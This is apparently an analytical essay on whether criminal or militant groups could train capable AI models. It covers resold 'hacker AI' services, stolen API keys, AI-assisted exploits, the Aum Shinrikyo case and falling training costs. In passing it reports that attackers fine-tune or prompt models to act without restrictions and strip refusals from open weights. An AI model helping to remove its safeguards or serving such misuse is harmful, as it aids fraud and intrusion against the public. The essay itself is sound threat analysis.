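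Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a modest number of examples, so that it gets better at one task or stops refusing certain requests. The agent that Rank and colleagues describe fine-tuned a small model for less than $35. Large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) is much more demanding. Prime Intellect used roughly $1.5 million of GPU time in its work on INTELLECT-3, and its engineers specialise in RL.

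A mid-sized model here has a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters, like the Olmo 3 models. The number of people needed for this task is especially uncertain, since Hugging Face thinks two or three could be enough.

Groups differ in which of these needs they can meet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing a possible attacker: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A ransomware gang may have money and good programmers but want profits within weeks, while a militant movement may be willing to wait years but have nobody who can keep a cluster running.

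### The models that criminals sell as their own

Sellers on criminal forums have advertised "hacker AI" since 2023. The first well-known product, WormGPT, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model that was then two years old. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later services also called WormGPT and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on an open-weight model from Mistral.

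Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and a centre at ITMO University in St Petersburg have since found from leaked source code that one such service used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, the model had instructions to act as an AI without restrictions, and it mostly retold public articles on computer security. The service could not write viruses that change their own code, though it advertised that it could. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that only about 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid.

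The seller of another product, Xanthorox, claimed it was a custom AI that ran on the seller's own machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox passed requests to several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, and concluded that attackers "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on existing ones.

A third seller, Luciferus, claimed to have its own model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was probably one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Oleg Skulkin, who heads threat intelligence at the Russian security company BI.ZONE, told Vedomosti that a seller's "own model" is usually an adapted open one.

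Security companies earn money from the fear of attackers, so they have little reason to play these products down, which makes their findings fairly convincing for the services they examined. The sellers had reached the second of the five tasks at most, and some had only written instructions for somebody else's model.

Some sellers no longer supply a model. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, whose buyers supply stolen access keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and saw many more mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek. Forum members rank these models by how readily they comply with requests, and some remove a model's refusals themselves. One reseller offered access to a GLM model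 for about a twentieth of the official price.

### What groups have done with existing models

A group can do serious harm with a model that someone else trained. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to help write the ransom demands. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime describes criminals using AI to write messages in many languages, imitate voices and automate their work.

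The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first case where Google believed attackers had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Several criminals had planned to use the attack against many targets at once. The flaw let them bypass the second step of a login, but they still needed a valid password. Google inferred that they had used AI from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. It did not think the model was Gemini.

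By the autumn at least one attacker had automated the whole process. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, as of September, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In November Google described one, exploit_agent, which it had found on an exposed server. The system compared popular web programs before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the system used both frontier models and models on local machines. Its operator had evidently built it around existing models, which takes skill but does not require training a model.

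Militant groups have mostly used AI for simple purposes, as far as public reports show. In 2024, for example, Islamic State supporters circulated videos in which AI-generated newsreaders reported the group's attacks.

Google considers the cost of premium models and powerful chips one of the main obstacles for attackers, many of whom steal access to both. Prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* describes an intruder who used a leaked access token to enter a company's cloud account, ran AI agents there and asked the provider for more powerful hardware. NTN24 reports that thieves ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day in some cases, and $1 million in total in the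 worst cases.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 GPU-hours, more than Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, including all the experiments for it. But much of the stolen money paid for access to finished models. A pre-training run also needs hundreds of connected GPUs for weeks, and a victim is likely to notice the bill long before the run ends.

### What the lack of reports shows

No public report seems to describe a criminal or militant group that has pre-trained a capable model. This is fairly weak evidence that none has. Investigators learn about models that somebody sells, leaks or uses in an attack they can study. A group that trained one for its own use would have no reason to advertise it, and its attacks could look to investigators much like those of a group using DeepSeek. If five groups had each trained a model, and outsiders had an independent one-in-five chance of discovering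 each one, the chance that they would have discovered none would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The lack of reports of such groups training their own models is stronger evidence about frontier models, because a secret frontier run would need a cluster that few organisations own. For mid-sized models, it mostly suggests that groups have had no reason to try. A gang that spent $3 million and a year on training would probably end up with a worse model than it could download for free, so we can't tell from its decision not to train one whether it could have.

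### The handicaps of secrecy

A group that did try to train a frontier model would lose most of the ways that developers working openly acquire know-how. Arcee could hire an outside firm to prepare its data, and Tencent could recruit particular specialists from ByteDance. A criminal group can match the pay of a small firm, but it can't offer a career, and any candidate it approaches might call the police.

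A group can partly solve this problem by disguising itself. In 2022 someone leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang with dozens of salaried staff. It had recruited some of them through ordinary job sites, and some seem not to have known whom they worked for. A gang could similarly hire programmers for an invented start-up. It would have more trouble deceiving people with experience of frontier training, because there are few of them and they tend to know one another.

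Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failure. Other AI developers discuss their work at conferences and with their suppliers. A secret group can still post an anonymous question about a crashed run or ask an AI agent, but it can't easily show its code and logs to an outside expert, who would need them to find a fault like SmolLM3's shared seed.

Large clusters are hard to hide. A group could rent a few hundred GPUs through a front company if the provider didn't look closely at its customer. But a cluster of 16,000 GPUs draws over 20 megawatts, and its owner has to deal with chip suppliers, a power company and usually a local authority.

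The group also has to survive until the work is done. Motif released its first competitive model about 17 months after it became a separate company. If the police had a 5% chance each month of breaking up a group (an illustrative figure), the group would have a 42% chance of lasting that long (0.95¹⁷). Even a few arrests could stop the training run, since perhaps only one person in a team of ten understands the data loader. Conti shut down within about three months of the leak.

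### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-studied case of a secret group attempting difficult technical work is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets of hundreds of millions of dollars by most estimates, and several young scientists with good degrees. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed some of its imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation.

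The biological programme failed completely. Its leader, Seiichi Endo, had been a graduate student in virology. From 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin from bacteria collected from soil, and sprayed the product from vehicles with no known effect. Danzig and colleagues could not establish which step had failed. The cult may never have had a suitable strain, or may have ruined one during production. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained of the smell. Scientists later found that the bacteria were an animal vaccine strain, which doesn't cause anthrax in people.

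The chemical programme went much further. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, made sarin in a laboratory within months in 1993. The cult killed eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo the next year, and injured thousands more. It also built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant leaked and never worked properly. Production on that scale needs chemical engineers as well as a laboratory chemist like Tsuchiya.

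Secrecy made these problems worse. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. In March it made an impure batch in a hurry because it expected a police raid, so the Tokyo attack killed fewer people than the cult's better sarin might have. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the chemical programme was more capable than the attack suggested. They compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, since most attempts fail but one may succeed.

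Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) puts more weight on how organisations manage their staff. She argues that money and qualified people aren't enough, because secrecy and poor management keep scientists from building on one another's work. Other scholars object that Aum is a poor test because its leaders were unusually erratic and promoted loyal followers over skilled ones. The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, support the view that the right experience matters more than a large organisation. The FBI concluded that one army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years prepared them, though a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this.

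Aum's experience applies only partly to AI training. Its trouble with the sarin plant resembles a training recipe that works in a small run and fails in a large one. Its harmless anthrax resembles a run that looks normal while a hidden bug weakens the model, since in both cases the team lacks a test that would reveal the fault. But AI engineers can copy code exactly, repeat a failed step within minutes and test their product without leaving the room. A failed training run also kills no one and produces no smell that neighbours could notice. The most important difference is that an AI group can download a finished model, which Aum could not do with a weapon.

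### When the finished weights are free

The main objection to treating know-how as protection against small groups is that a group running a downloaded model needs hardly any of the skills that went into training it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. For cyber tasks, the lag is five to thirteen months, according to the Russian study that Kommersant describes. Stolen weights could shorten that delay, though probably only a state could steal them from a well-protected company.

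The developer of a closed model can change its safeguards or close a user's account, but as Zhang points out, nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and those people can train away the safeguards.

The objection is largely right about capabilities that open-weight models already have. It applies less to future capabilities, because someone with know-how and chips has to train each new model and decide to release its weights. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, groups would keep today's models, which they could fine-tune and run with better software. To get much beyond that level, they would have to steal access or do large-scale RL and pre-training themselves, and then their lack of know-how would matter again.

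### Two effects of cheaper training

Training also gets cheaper each year, which might eventually let small groups train their own models instead of relying on anyone else's weights. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. There is also a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders' models improve too.

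The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the rate for language models. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, and GPUs double the computing power per dollar every two years, the cost of a fixed result falls by a factor of

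3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 per year

At that rate, a model that costs $15 million today, as Motif 3 did, would cost about $200,000 in three years. A company that kept spending $1 billion a year would by then get 76 times as much effective compute. It would still be ahead by the same ratio, or by more if it raised its budget, as the leading companies have done.

Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that every actor benefits equally from better methods. A small group without experienced engineers would benefit later, or would waste some of the saving on failed runs, so a lack of know-how delays the access effect. Pilz and colleagues also assume that each actor can use only the AI models it trains itself, though they acknowledge that released weights are an exception. A group with $200,000 could download a better model today instead of waiting three years to train its own Motif 3.

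### Which harms need a frontier model

How much a group's distance from the frontier matters depends on whether its opponents also use AI. Writing convincing fraud messages in good Japanese takes a fixed level of ability, which open-weight models reached some time ago. A fraudster can still use an older model for this, though a better one would save some effort.

Attacks on known software flaws are similar, except that the attacker has to act before the target installs the update. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says most attackers still use known, unfixed flaws, but faster and at larger scale (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). An older model can do this as long as the targets are slow to update.

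To find new flaws in well-defended software, a group does need to stay near the frontier, unless its victims can't afford the best tools. The software's owners can search it first with the best available model and fix what they find, so a group with an older model would have to find what a stronger one had missed. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their advantage to offer tools that detect and block attacks from weaker models.

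Biological weapons are the most worrying case of a threat that requires a fixed level of capability. The knowledge needed to grow an old disease doesn't change when a better model comes out, and Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find cures for toxic agents made with a weaker one. A dangerous model also doesn't have to be large. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so a small team of specialists might be able to afford to train a biological model that it couldn't download.

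Open-weight models already contain some of the relevant knowledge. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The best models came within five points of the score OpenAI estimated for human experts.

Jonas Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued in 2023 that language models might remove some of the obstacles that earlier weapons programmes met. A chatbot might well have told Endo to check his anthrax strain. Whether it could have made his laboratory competent is less clear, because written tests of chatbots measure only knowledge that can be put into words. The remaining barriers are laboratory skill and controls on dangerous materials. A group's inability to train a frontier model does not prevent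 it from getting this kind of help.

### When a state helps

A group that receives chips, money or experts from a state can do much more than a small group on its own. The Houthi movement in Yemen is a recent example from another field. It has fired long-range missiles and drones at ships and at Israel, and in 2024 a panel of UN experts reported that it could not have developed and produced such complex weapons without foreign support. The panel said this support included training as well as parts, and traced much of it to Iran and its ally Hezbollah. The Houthis are much larger than a small group, but they too lacked engineers with the right experience and got the know-how from others.

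A state could help a group train AI models in the same way, by lending it a few engineers and a cluster like the one South Korea provided for Motif. There seems to be no public case of a government teaching a militant or criminal group to train models.

Teaching an allied militia to train its own models would usually be a poor use of a state's experts. Even hackers who work for states use models they didn't train. Google Threat Intelligence Group has reported that Chinese and North Korean groups used Gemini and other commercial products to look for software flaws, and that some of the Chinese groups pooled many accounts to hide what they were doing. A government could strengthen the militia by giving it a finished model on a couple of servers. It could also keep the model on its own machines and let the militia send requests, so that it could monitor how the militia used the model and cut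 off access if the two fell out.
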